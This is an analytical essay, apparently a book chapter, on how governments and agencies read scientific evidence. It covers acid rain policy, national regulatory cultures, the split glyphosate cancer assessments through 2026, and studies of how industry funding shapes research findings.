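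West Germany and the United States did not fit the scheme's predictions on ozone. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large reductions by the end of the negotiations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that falling abatement costs and the chance to sell the necessary technology made countries more willing to accept strict rules. DuPont's prospects make this explanation plausible for the United States. But if researchers look for a fall in costs only after a dragger changes sides, they can explain away any such case. Testing the explanation would require cost estimates made before the country changed its position. The United States can't provide a second test on acid rain, because the European monitoring network did not cover it and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta left it out.

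Even if the table predicted every policy position correctly, it would not show how governments read the science. Two governments with the same reading can take opposite sides if one requires stronger evidence before acting. Linking a government's stake to its reading requires separate evidence, such as private assessments that differ from public ones, or a reading that changes when the stake changes but the scientific evidence does not.

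Replying to critics, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also accept that governments respond to vulnerability as they perceive it, and that science informs this perception. This is surely right, but it means that a government's stake depends partly on how it reads the evidence. A government that learns its forests are dying, for example, recognizes an interest in clean air that it did not know it had.

### Acid rain in West Germany and Britain

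In the 1970s West Germany and Britain both burned a great deal of coal, and both opposed specific limits on sulphur. Because they resisted, the 1979 European convention on air pollution contained no binding obligation to reduce emissions. In *Reversing Course*, Sprinz and Wahl trace West German policy from that point.

The West German government had known in principle since the late 1960s that air pollution could travel long distances and harm forests. After the oil price shock it wanted to rely on coal and nuclear power, and in 1975 Chancellor Schmidt met leaders of industry and the trade unions to discuss environmental policy. The outcome of the meeting favoured industry, and the unions agreed to put economic issues first. The government's policy on sulphur was to do more research. Taller chimneys dealt with local pollution by spreading it more widely. Requests for help from Scandinavia,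 where acid rain was damaging lakes, had no effect.

In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and his colleagues published results that suggested a strong link between sulphur dioxide and dying forests. *Der Spiegel*, a news magazine, ran an influential series on forest death in November 1981. A year later West Germany's federal and state governments reported that 7.7 percent of the country's forest was damaged. Without conclusive proof, they named air pollution as a major cause, alongside natural ones such as drought, frost and disease. In the next surveys, the share of forest with at least medium damage was 10 percent in 1983 and 17 percent in 1984. By 1983 West Germany supported the Nordic countries' proposal for a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions, which became the Helsinki Protocol of 1985.

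The government then spent about 250 million marks on some 660 research projects between 1982 and 1988. Researchers continued to find that air pollution was only one of many causes of forest death. West Germany kept the strict controls it had adopted without waiting for this work.

The forest surveys changed what West Germans believed they had to lose, but it is hard to say how much of the country's reversal they caused. The Green Party was winning seats at the same time. Sprinz and Wahl also describe abatement costs as comparatively low, and the country already had the engineering experience and legal framework to deal with sulphur.

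In Britain the state owned the main polluter, the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which supplied electricity to England and Wales. The CEGB mostly burned coal, which it bought from another state-owned body, the National Coal Board. Fitting power stations with equipment to remove sulphur would have raised electricity prices or public spending. Much of the sulphur blew abroad, where the best-known damage was to Scandinavian lakes, and the British were less alarmed about their forests than the West Germans were about theirs. The table classes a country in this position as a dragger, and Britain did refuse to sign the Helsinki Protocol.

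The British government said that scientists had not yet shown that cutting British emissions would bring enough benefit to justify the cost. In 1983 the CEGB and the Coal Board agreed to pay for a large research programme on Scandinavian waters, which the Royal Society ran with the Norwegian and Swedish academies. The West German government had also admitted that it lacked proof. The two governments probably differed less in how they read the evidence than in their policies, though they were talking partly about different damage. They disagreed mainly about what to do before they had proof, and West Germany had itself taken the British position a few years earlier.

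### Hajer's objection

Many critics of British policy concluded that ministers and the CEGB used science as a "fig leaf", asking for more research because they did not want to pay. The Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer rejected this view in *The Politics of Environmental Discourse* (1995), which compares acid rain policy in Britain and the Netherlands. He argued that British officials had long handled pollution case by case, once scientists had demonstrated damage and engineers had found an affordable remedy. Officials used to working this way could sincerely think it irresponsible to spend large sums on an unproven link. In Hajer's account, the demand for proof was part of how they understood the problem, and it shaped what they saw as their interests.

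Hajer called the groups on each side *discourse coalitions*. Their members share a way of talking about a problem and the practices that go with it, but they need not share interests or mean exactly the same thing. A *story-line*, a short account that makes a complicated problem easy to discuss, holds them together. One British coalition held that sound science must come before expensive action. The other held that acid rain was a symptom of a wider problem and that prevention would pay for itself. Hajer found that the second way of talking became more common in Britain during the 1980s, while official practice largely followed the first.

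His account is most convincing about sincerity. An official can ask for proof because his profession taught him to, and a critic who assumes a hidden motive will misread him. But the British approach grew up alongside coal and heavy industry and placed few demands on them, so industrial interests could have shaped the tradition long before anyone applied it to acid rain. Officials could then sincerely defend a standard that suited the polluter. A historian could not tell from public arguments whether this happened, and would need to see whether the same officials demanded less proof when the evidence favoured coal.

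West Germany is a difficult case for Hajer too. Its officials also asked for more research, but stopped within a few years, once they believed their own forests were dying. Hajer could answer that "forest death" was a powerful story-line because it grouped many kinds of tree damage under one name and made pollution seem the obvious cause. Later research, which found many causes, gives that answer some support. But the surveys also counted real damaged trees on West German land, and a story about Scandinavian lakes had not persuaded the same government.

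Two details in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's notes make it harder to speak of a single British view. Citing a study by Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen and Jim Skea, they report that the Department of the Environment was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol but Prime Minister Thatcher overruled it. The department had the same scientific evidence and administrative tradition as the rest of the government. Britain also objected to the 1980 baseline for the 30 percent cut, because it could easily have met a target measured from the early 1970s. This objection was about credit for past reductions, and ministers could have made it whatever they believed about the lakes.

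## How national institutions decide what counts as proof

Hajer attributed British officials' demand for proof to how they were used to working. Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar trained in law, makes a similar argument about whole countries. In *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, she accepts that economic interest explains some differences between governments. France, for example, relied heavily on nuclear power and reacted calmly to the Chernobyl accident. But she thinks such explanations work in only a limited number of cases, because governments often adopt policies that burden their own industries and tend to respond in the same style to unrelated risks.

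The argument about burdens is the weaker of the two. DuPont's support for a CFC treaty shows that a costly rule can suit a domestic firm if it costs foreign competitors more, so one has to know who pays before concluding that a government acted against its industry's interest. It is harder to explain by economic stakes why a country's style stays consistent, because its stakes change from one chemical or technology to the next.

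### Political culture

*Political culture* means a state's lasting habits of framing risks, consulting parties and justifying decisions. Jasanoff describes several ways countries differ in these habits, three of which directly concern how governments handle evidence.

*Framing* is the choice of what to treat as the problem. American regulators decided that genetic engineering posed no special hazard as a technique, and that they should focus on its products. British policymakers remained worried about the process itself, which they thought nobody understood well enough. Many Germans also saw a political danger, because the technique seemed to give the state unregulated power over nature and human identity, and Germany passed a law specifically on genetic engineering. A study showing that a modified maize is safe to eat would therefore address much of what concerned American regulators, but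 it would do little to settle German concerns about state power.

*Regulatory style* covers whom officials consult, how openly they work and how they settle conflicts. American agencies invite comments from anyone and publish their reasons, and opponents can sue them over the quality of their technical analysis. British officials used to negotiate standards with individual firms. Germany relied on expert bodies that represented the main interests in society. *Interactions between scientists and public officials* (Coppock, 1985) concludes that for officials in the United States, developing and interpreting the evidence properly matters more than consulting everyone concerned, while in West Germany consultation matters more.

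Countries also differ in what they treat as *acceptable evidence*. In the 1970s and 1980s, American agencies worked hard to estimate cancer risk numerically, while European governments preferred qualitative judgements about the weight of the evidence. British decisions drew their credibility from the reputation of the civil servants who made them, and German decisions from the agreement of a representative committee. These habits affect the *standard of proof*, which is the strength of evidence an institution's rules require before it can accept a claim. An agency that expects to defend a number in court needs a different kind of study from one that has to satisfy a committee.

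### Why American regulators' science came under attack

The largest early comparison, *Controlling Chemicals* by Ronald Brickman, Jasanoff and Thomas Ilgen (1985), examined how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany regulated toxic chemicals. All four were rich democracies with large chemical industries, and they faced many of the same substances at about the same time. These similarities make differences in law and administration easier to see, although four countries are too few to rule out other causes. According to Jasanoff's summary, the European countries gave carcinogens less priority than the United States did and did not develop comparable programmes of testing and risk assessment.

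Americans also argued about the science much more in public. Jasanoff (1992) explains why in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*. From 1969 Congress passed laws that required regulators to prevent future harm as well as control existing pollution. The courts then allowed the EPA to act on incomplete evidence. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties". The EPA therefore had to estimate the effects of low doses. Researchers normally settle questions of method among themselves over time, such as how to determine a rat's exposure to formaldehyde, but the EPA often had to choose a method before they had agreed on one.

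The EPA also had to make its choices in public, and anyone who disliked a proposed rule could contest them before a scientific advisory committee or a court. A company whose real objection was the cost of a rule often had a better chance of stopping it by attacking the study behind it, and an environmental group that wanted a stricter rule had the same incentive. The EPA could not easily appear neutral because it was usually a party to the dispute.

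Some of the attacks were justified. One EPA consultant had run an epidemiological study without contemporaneous controls, and in 1980 a National Research Council committee found that the agency's pesticide office was pushing numerical risk estimates further than the science allowed. A closed European committee might have made similar mistakes without outsiders noticing. The amount of public dispute is therefore poor evidence of whether European parties agreed about the science, or whether the science in American disputes was unusually weak.

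### Canada and the United States

Canada and the United States are a closer match because their economies are integrated and they largely share a scientific community. In *Risk, Science, and Politics* (1994), Kathryn Harrison and George Hoberg compared how the two countries regulated seven suspected carcinogens, including dioxin, asbestos, saccharin and the pesticides Alar and alachlor. They found open conflict over science in the United States and a more private, case-by-case approach in Canada. Economic stakes clearly mattered in some cases, such as when the government of Canada, a major asbestos exporter, opposed the American ban of 1989.

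Dioxin shows how far apart two methods can put regulators who start from the same data. A two-year rat experiment, which Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical published in 1978, found no harmful effect at 1,000 picograms (trillionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day. Canadian officials assumed that dioxin has a safe threshold and divided this dose by a safety factor of 100:

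1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 picograms per kilogram per day

The EPA assumed there is no threshold. It fitted the rats' tumour data with a model that is nearly a straight line at low doses, then calculated the dose that would add a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. That dose was about 0.006 picograms, more than 1,600 times lower than the Canadian figure.

Part of this gap is a policy choice, because a risk limit of one in a million cannot be derived from the science. If the EPA had accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000, which many regulators would consider high, its dose would have been about 0.6 picograms, still some 17 times below the Canadian figure. The rest of the disagreement was about whether dioxin has a threshold, a factual question that could not be settled with the rat experiment.

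Harrison (1991), in *Between science and politics*, notes that the EPA relied on mathematical models and the Canadian health department on safety factors for several chemicals besides dioxin. She takes this as a sign of national styles, but points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed dioxin differently from the EPA. She finds the "American" style most clearly in agencies carrying out the environmental, health and safety laws that Congress had passed since 1970, and thinks older, more closed habits may survive elsewhere in the government.

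### Three assessments of glyphosate

Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup. In March 2015 IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency agreed with the European authority in 2017, calling glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer in people.

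The distinction between hazard and risk explains less of the disagreement between these conclusions than commentators often suggest. A *hazard* assessment determines whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, and a *risk* assessment estimates how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. IARC assesses only hazard, so a regulator could accept its conclusion and still find the risk to consumers negligible. But EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard, and so was the EPA's label, although the EPA's 2016 draft limited it to doses relevant to people.

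The choice of studies explains more of the disagreement. IARC's rules allow it to use published research and public government documents. Its working group considered tests of glyphosate alone and of commercial mixtures such as Roundup, which contain other chemicals. EFSA assessed only glyphosate because EU law leaves the mixtures to national governments, and the EPA also concentrated on the pure chemical. Both regulators read the full reports of unpublished experiments that manufacturers submitted, since the law makes manufacturers pay for safety testing. IARC's group excluded several of these experiments because the public summaries gave too little detail. The EPA has pointed out that it used 15 animal cancer studies while IARC used eight.

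| | IARC, 2015 | EFSA, 2015 | EPA, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | Glyphosate and commercial mixtures | Glyphosate alone | Mainly glyphosate alone |
| Question | Hazard | Hazard, then risk | Hazard, with emphasis on realistic doses, then risk |
| Unpublished company studies | Only with enough public detail | Full reports | Full reports |
| Conclusion | Probably carcinogenic | Unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard | Not likely to be carcinogenic |

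Charles Benbrook's *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions on the genotoxicity of glyphosate-based herbicides?* (2019) compares the tests for genetic damage that each agency listed. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests that manufacturers had commissioned, and 99 percent of those were negative. IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed tests, and 83 of its 118 were positive. Benbrook has worked as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, but anyone can check his counts against the agencies' tables. It is unclear from the counts why the results differ. Company tests may find less damage because of who pays for them, or published tests may find more because many used mixtures and journals favour positive results.

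Regulators and IARC also disagreed about experiments they had all seen. In a mouse study that a contract laboratory finished for Monsanto in 1983, pathologists eventually counted kidney tumours in 1 of 49 untreated males, 0 of 49 at the low dose, 1 of 50 at the middle dose and 3 of 50 at the high dose. IARC's group tested for a trend across all four groups, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.034, significant by the usual convention. Comparing the high-dose mice directly with the untreated ones gives about 0.32, far from significant. European assessors gave more weight to direct comparisons and to tumour rates in untreated mice from other experiments. They also discounted tumours at extremely high doses, and glyphosate made up 3 percent of the high-dose mice's diet in this study.

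The original pathologist had not reported the one tumour in the untreated group. After the EPA raised concerns about the study in the mid-1980s, a pathologist working for Monsanto re-examined the slides and found it. Without that tumour, the trend test would give a p-value of about 0.008. As with the dieldrin slides, a judgement about one piece of tissue changed the apparent strength of the evidence before any agency applied its rules.

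IARC's publication rule also excluded evidence that did not come from manufacturers. A US government study of about 54,000 pesticide applicators found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that most concerned IARC, but this result was not published until November 2017. Kate Kelland of Reuters reported in *Cancer agency left in the dark over glyphosate evidence* (2017) that Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's working group and had also worked on the study, knew of the unpublished data. He testified that the data would have made IARC's classification less likely. Balter's *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?* describes how another team analysed the study together with several others and found "a compelling link". That team concentrated on the most heavily exposed people, which is reasonable if any effect is small but gives more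 weight to a few studies with uncertain measurements of exposure.

### Institutional rules and alleged industry influence

The differences in rules are large enough to have produced the split even if nobody was protecting a stake. They also fit the pattern of agreement better than differences between countries do. Monsanto was an American company in 2015, yet European regulators reached the conclusion that suited it. The disagreement was between regulators who assess products under pesticide law and a research agency that reviews published science. One would not expect that division from national economic interest or national political culture, although several European firms also made glyphosate and so had a stake in the outcome.

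There is nonetheless good evidence that Monsanto tried to influence the literature. The journal *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* published a set of papers criticising IARC's finding and described the set as "an independent review". The campaign group Center for Biological Diversity points to written evidence that a Monsanto employee extensively edited one manuscript, although the disclosure stated that no employee had reviewed it. Henderson (2026), in *Journal Retracts Hallmark Glyphosate Safety Study, Increasing Cancer Concerns*, reports that another journal withdrew one of the most influential safety papers, a review from 2000, over its alleged dependence on the company. In Europe, Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden found in a 2019 report for members of the European Parliament that the German agency that first drafted the EU assessment had copied about half of its discussion of published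 health studies from the manufacturers' application. The agency replied that this was normal practice.

Such influence is serious whether or not glyphosate is harmful, but it did not necessarily change the regulators' conclusions. EFSA and the EPA had the original laboratory reports, so a favourable review article probably mattered less to them than to doctors and journalists. Copied text is more worrying, because an assessor who copies a manufacturer's description of a study may also adopt the manufacturer's judgement of it.

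It would be more telling if an agency departed from its own rules in the manufacturer's favour. A federal appeals court found something close to this in 2022, when it held, among other things, that the EPA had not followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer. GeekWeek's Polish news report *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi* recounts that the court set aside the agency's conclusion on human health and sent it back for reconsideration. Balter also reports, citing confidential sources, that the EPA disregarded the conclusions of some of its own research scientists. Pressure from industry could explain these departures, but so could an office's reluctance to abandon a conclusion it had defended for decades.

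People on the other side had financial stakes too. Christopher Portier, a statistician who advised IARC's working group, became a paid consultant to law firms suing Monsanto soon after the group met. IARC had already reached its conclusion, so the payments cannot explain it, but they are a reason to read his later criticism of EFSA carefully.

### Glyphosate in 2026

In 2026 the American dispute over glyphosate spread within the government. President Trump signed an order in February to increase domestic production of the chemical. According to NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026), the order helped cause a split with some supporters of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, who want to restrict glyphosate.

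In June the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Hjelmaas (2026) explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that if the EPA has registered a pesticide and approved its label without a cancer warning, federal law blocks state lawsuits against the maker for failing to give one. A jury in a civil case has to decide only whether harm is more likely than not, so juries could find against Monsanto on evidence that had not persuaded the EPA. The ruling makes the EPA's reading of the evidence decisive for such claims and gives Bayer, Monsanto's owner, a larger stake in it. Bayer's earlier settlements had cost up to $11 billion, and Balter reports that a judge later approved another worth up to $7.25 billion.

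The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) started its own review of glyphosate. Its head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has campaigned against the chemical for years. In late 2025, NIEHS, the department's institute for environmental health research, received a request to examine whether glyphosate causes cancer. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for reviewing the animal studies. The researchers originally aimed to reach a formal conclusion about the level of evidence but later decided to write journal papers instead, according to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*.

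Three papers appeared online in November, before peer review. Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* quotes their main findings. The review of human studies found a positive association between glyphosate and cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. The animal review covered six experiments in mice and nine in rats and found treatment-related tumours in several organs. The researchers wrote that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study. The EPA had also counted 15 animal studies, though the two sets may differ. If they largely overlap, the selection of studies cannot explain why the institute was more worried than the EPA.

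Commentators read these papers in opposite ways. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026), a sceptical blog post, argues that the papers contain no new data and show little sign of a link, and points out that Kennedy had promised his supporters action on glyphosate. Balter stresses that none of the papers supports the conclusion that glyphosate is safe. Kennedy's position is a good reason to check the reviews closely, but researchers writing to please him would probably have kept the formal conclusion and left out some of the caveats.

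The EPA will still decide whether glyphosate stays on the market. National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026) describes a September agreement that lets the health department supply research but leaves the EPA free to decide how much weight to give it. The EPA had planned to finish its new assessment in late 2026, but *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) gives early 2027. The agencies' legal duties and their leaders' political commitments may explain why the two lean in different directions on glyphosate. National political culture cannot explain a difference within the same government.

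### Did Europe and America change places?

David Vogel (2012) argues in *The Politics of Precaution* that American rules on health and the environment were generally stricter than European ones from about 1960 to 1990, and that European rules have more often been stricter since. Such a quick reversal would be unexpected if attitudes to risk came from a political culture that lasts for decades. Some of Jasanoff's own examples fit Vogel's account, since European countries were slower than the United States to regulate airborne lead and CFCs but later overtook it in cutting sulphur emissions. Vogel attributes the change to public pressure, the preferences of influential officials and the criteria governments use to assess risks. These causes are largely matters of political position, which can change at an election.

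Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers had already disputed an early version of this claim in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (2002), arguing that neither side was consistently more precautionary. Europe was stricter about growth hormones in beef, for instance, while the United States was stricter about the risk of blood donors transmitting mad cow disease.

Famous disputes are a poor sample for settling this, since many became famous because Europe and America disagreed. James Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, therefore listed almost 3,000 risks, picked 100 at random and compared how strictly each side regulated them in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference in average strictness across the sample. They did find some evidence of a modest shift towards stricter European rules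 after about 1990, but the most common pattern was no change in which side was stricter. Vogel could reply that a random sample gives minor risks as much weight as those that voters and governments care about. His claim may hold for prominent new disputes but not for regulation as a whole.

Either result counts against the idea that Europeans are cautious by culture and Americans are not, as does the EU's 2023 decision to renew its approval of glyphosate for ten years. Jasanoff's account mostly holds, because it concerns how governments justify decisions rather than how strict they are. A country can keep justifying its decisions with numbers while loosening its limits. But she also contrasts an American preference for measurable risk with a European preference for *precaution*, which means avoiding damage in advance even when its likelihood is uncertain. That contrast looks too neat, because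 the 1976 decision on lead in petrol, which freed the EPA from "95% certainties", was in effect precautionary.

### Whether culture is only a leftover

Jasanoff acknowledges that many scholars see political culture as just "the residue that remains after other efforts at rational explanation have failed". The criticism is fair when a researcher turns to culture only after interests, laws and parties have failed to explain a case, because a cultural explanation used this way can fit any outcome and so can't be tested.

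One can avoid this by describing a country's habits from one set of disputes and checking whether they recur in another. *Regulatory diversity*, Erik Millstone's review in Issues in Science and Technology of Jasanoff's later book *Designs on Nature* (2005), allows a rough check. In disputes over biotechnology, American officials justified decisions by the authority of science, British officials by expertise and German officials by the rationality of their institutions. Earlier studies of chemicals had found a similar pattern, though the technology and the companies were different. This recurrence is some evidence that the habits last, but the evidence is weaker because it relies heavily on one scholar's interpretation of both sets of cases.

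It is harder to tell whether culture or law causes these differences. American courts can overturn a decision as "arbitrary or capricious", which alone gives agencies good reason to prefer numbers. Harrison's comparison of the EPA and the FDA also suggests that law matters, because the two agencies shared a national culture but worked under different statutes. Jasanoff objects that such explanations take the legal structure for granted and cannot account for changes in it. Her objection is reasonable over the long run, since Americans chose to let companies and campaigners sue their regulators. But for a particular decision, the statute affects the outcome more directly than culture does and is much easier to check. British regulators once negotiated standards flexibly with individual firms, and according to Jasanoff they did so somewhat less when European rules required more uniformity.

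## How funding shapes the evidence that others read

Nearly all the company tests of glyphosate for genetic damage were negative and most of the published ones were positive, but those counts cannot show whether funding caused the difference. Researchers in other fields have looked for a *funding effect*, a statistical association between who pays for a study and what it finds or concludes, and they usually find one. The association can have several causes, some innocent. Whatever its cause, it can mislead regulators, doctors and journalists who have no stake of their own.

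### Sponsored studies of drugs and devices

Medicine has the most evidence on the effects of funding. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from an international network that summarises health research, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Its main results are risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in one group by how often it happens in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

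| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies did. If the conclusions matched the results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that they matched in about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies.

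The figure for agreement between results and conclusions bears most directly on how authors read their evidence. A company that tested only excellent drugs would get more favourable results and conclusions without misinterpreting anything, but the quality of a drug cannot explain why a paper's conclusion departs from its own results. But the evidence for this figure is thin, since it comes from six papers and the interval nearly reaches 1. The ratio also does not show which way the conclusions departed from the results.

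Sponsored studies met the usual standards at least as well as other studies. They were better at blinding, or keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane found no difference in how studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. It concluded that the industry bias comes from something the standard checks do not measure.

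### Whether better drugs explain the difference

Companies may simply pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to expect will work. Oostrom (2024) tested this explanation in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

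Three trials are too few to support a general conclusion, so Oostrom made the same comparison across a large set of randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial. Sponsored drugs looked better partly because companies tested more effective drugs and compared them with weaker ones. But the 49 percent difference remains when trials test the same drug against the same alternatives.

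Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from trials going unpublished. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the effect shrank a great deal. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, trial lengths or patients to favour their products, although she could not have detected every design choice from her data.

This finding helps to explain Cochrane's puzzle. The standard checks examine one study at a time, and even a flawless trial can mislead readers if the company has left others unpublished. The finding also fits an older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), which found that company-funded research was less likely to be published and more likely to favour the funder. None of the 13 studies that examined methods found that those of company-funded research were poorer.

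### Reviews of passive smoking and studies of meat

Doctors and officials often read a review of the literature instead of the original studies, so the reviewer's judgement has a lot of influence. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors judged the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and 29 of those had authors who had taken tobacco money or joined in industry-sponsored activities. After Barnes and Bero allowed for quality, peer review, topic and year, industry affiliation was the only factor still associated with finding no harm. The odds ratio was 88.4 (95 percent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

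That odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of probabilities. BMJ's news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* says that affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to find no harm. But it also reports that 94 percent of affiliated reviews found no harm, which implies 29 out of 31. That leaves 10 out of 75 among the other reviews, or 13 percent, so affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to find no harm. The odds ratio is much larger because it compares odds of 29 to 2 with odds of 10 to 65, and odds ratios become very large when nearly everyone in one group agrees. The confidence interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews reached a different conclusion.

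A sevenfold difference is still very large for people reviewing much the same literature, but it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. Some of the reviews came from symposium proceedings, and a tobacco company choosing speakers would naturally invite scientists who already doubted the harm.

Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in research on meat. In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, they classified the conclusions of 500 studies before looking at the studies' ties to industry. Of the 63 studies funded by the meat industry, 47 reached favourable conclusions and one reached an unfavourable conclusion. Among independently funded studies, 10 percent were favourable and 61 percent unfavourable. The odds ratio for a favourable conclusion was 16.4 for studies with industry ties of any kind.

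However, the comparison combines studies of different questions. A study counted as favourable if it found no harm where harm might be expected, or if it found that meat improved nutrition. An industry could therefore produce much of this gap by funding research on protein and leaving cancer research to others, even if every study were accurate.

### Choosing questions and researchers

The tobacco industry benefited from choosing which research questions to support. It supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His research was sound, but each newly identified cause of lung cancer made it easier to dispute how much cigarettes were to blame.

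Social media companies may have a comparable influence. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journal's rules would have required them to disclose, but only a fifth of the articles disclosed such a tie anywhere. Articles with ties were unusually rare in research on how the platforms work and unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which directs attention to users' choices rather than the companies' products.

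This preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, did not examine whether the articles' findings favoured the companies. It also defines a tie broadly, to include having recently written a paper with a company's employee. The difference in topics could also arise because an experiment on sharing headlines may need a platform's help more than a study of network structure does. Still, if a funder can influence which questions researchers ask, an agency that later reviews the answers will not notice the questions that were not asked. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* similarly argues that researchers are less likely to start projects that do not fit a funder's priorities, whether the funder is public or private.

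A funder can also look for scientists whose methods already give the answers it wants, which the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call *industrial selection*. An essay in Zócalo Public Square describes their main example, drugs for irregular heartbeat. Irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks, so in the 1970s some researchers tested whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, while others tested whether patients lived longer. Drug companies mostly funded the first group, which correctly reported that the drugs made the heartbeat regular. Doctors then prescribed the drugs, which raised the death rate, and more than 100,000 patients may have died before this became clear.

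Nobody in this example had to change their methods or opinions, so asking individual scientists whether money influenced them would have revealed nothing. The same essay describes a dispute that began in 2016, when researchers revealed that the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry group, had paid Harvard doctors in the 1960s for a review that played down sugar's part in heart disease and blamed fat. Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, replied that the doctors already believed fat was to blame, and that John Yudkin, the best-known critic of sugar, took money from the dairy and egg industries. Their reply defends the doctors' honesty well, but it doesn't show that the literature was unaffected, because paying people for what they already believe gives that belief more space in journals.

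Industry support also tends to go to relatively few people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted the years in which each author had worked with or received money from each company, and found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the total. In drug research, Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* describes a study that found more than half of lead investigators had personal financial ties to the industry. These ties were associated with positive results even after the researchers controlled for who had funded the trial. Companies may seek out optimistic investigators, or investigators may become more optimistic once they have ties, and the association is consistent with either explanation.

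### Selective sharing

A company can also influence what evidence people see without altering any research, by choosing which studies to release. Suppose that a chemical is harmful and that a fifth of small studies miss the harm. A company funds 20 small studies, of which 16 find harm and 4 do not, and releases only those 4. Of 5 independent studies, 4 find harm and 1 does not. Readers then see 4 studies that find harm and 5 that do not.

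Bayes' rule gives the effect of studies on a reader who starts with a probability of 0.5 that a chemical is harmful. If a fifth of studies of a harmful chemical miss the harm, and a fifth of studies of a harmless chemical find harm that isn't there, each finding of harm has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each null finding has a ratio of 1/4.

| Studies the reader counts | Harm | No harm | Combined ratio | Probability of harm |
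|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent studies only | 4 | 1 | 64 | 0.98 |
| Independent studies and the firm's released studies | 4 | 5 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| All 25 studies | 20 | 5 | about 1 billion | over 0.99 |

If the chemical were harmless, the firm would have had about 16 null studies to release. A reader who knew that it had run 20 studies could therefore treat its release of only 4 as strong evidence of harm. A reader without that number could ignore everything from the firm and still reach 0.98 in this example, but ignoring company research as a general rule would discard a lot of useful evidence. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* notes that in some fields companies may be the only source of research money.

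Registers solve part of the problem by listing trials before anyone knows the results. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and Oostrom found a smaller funding effect after that. Other rules and habits changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

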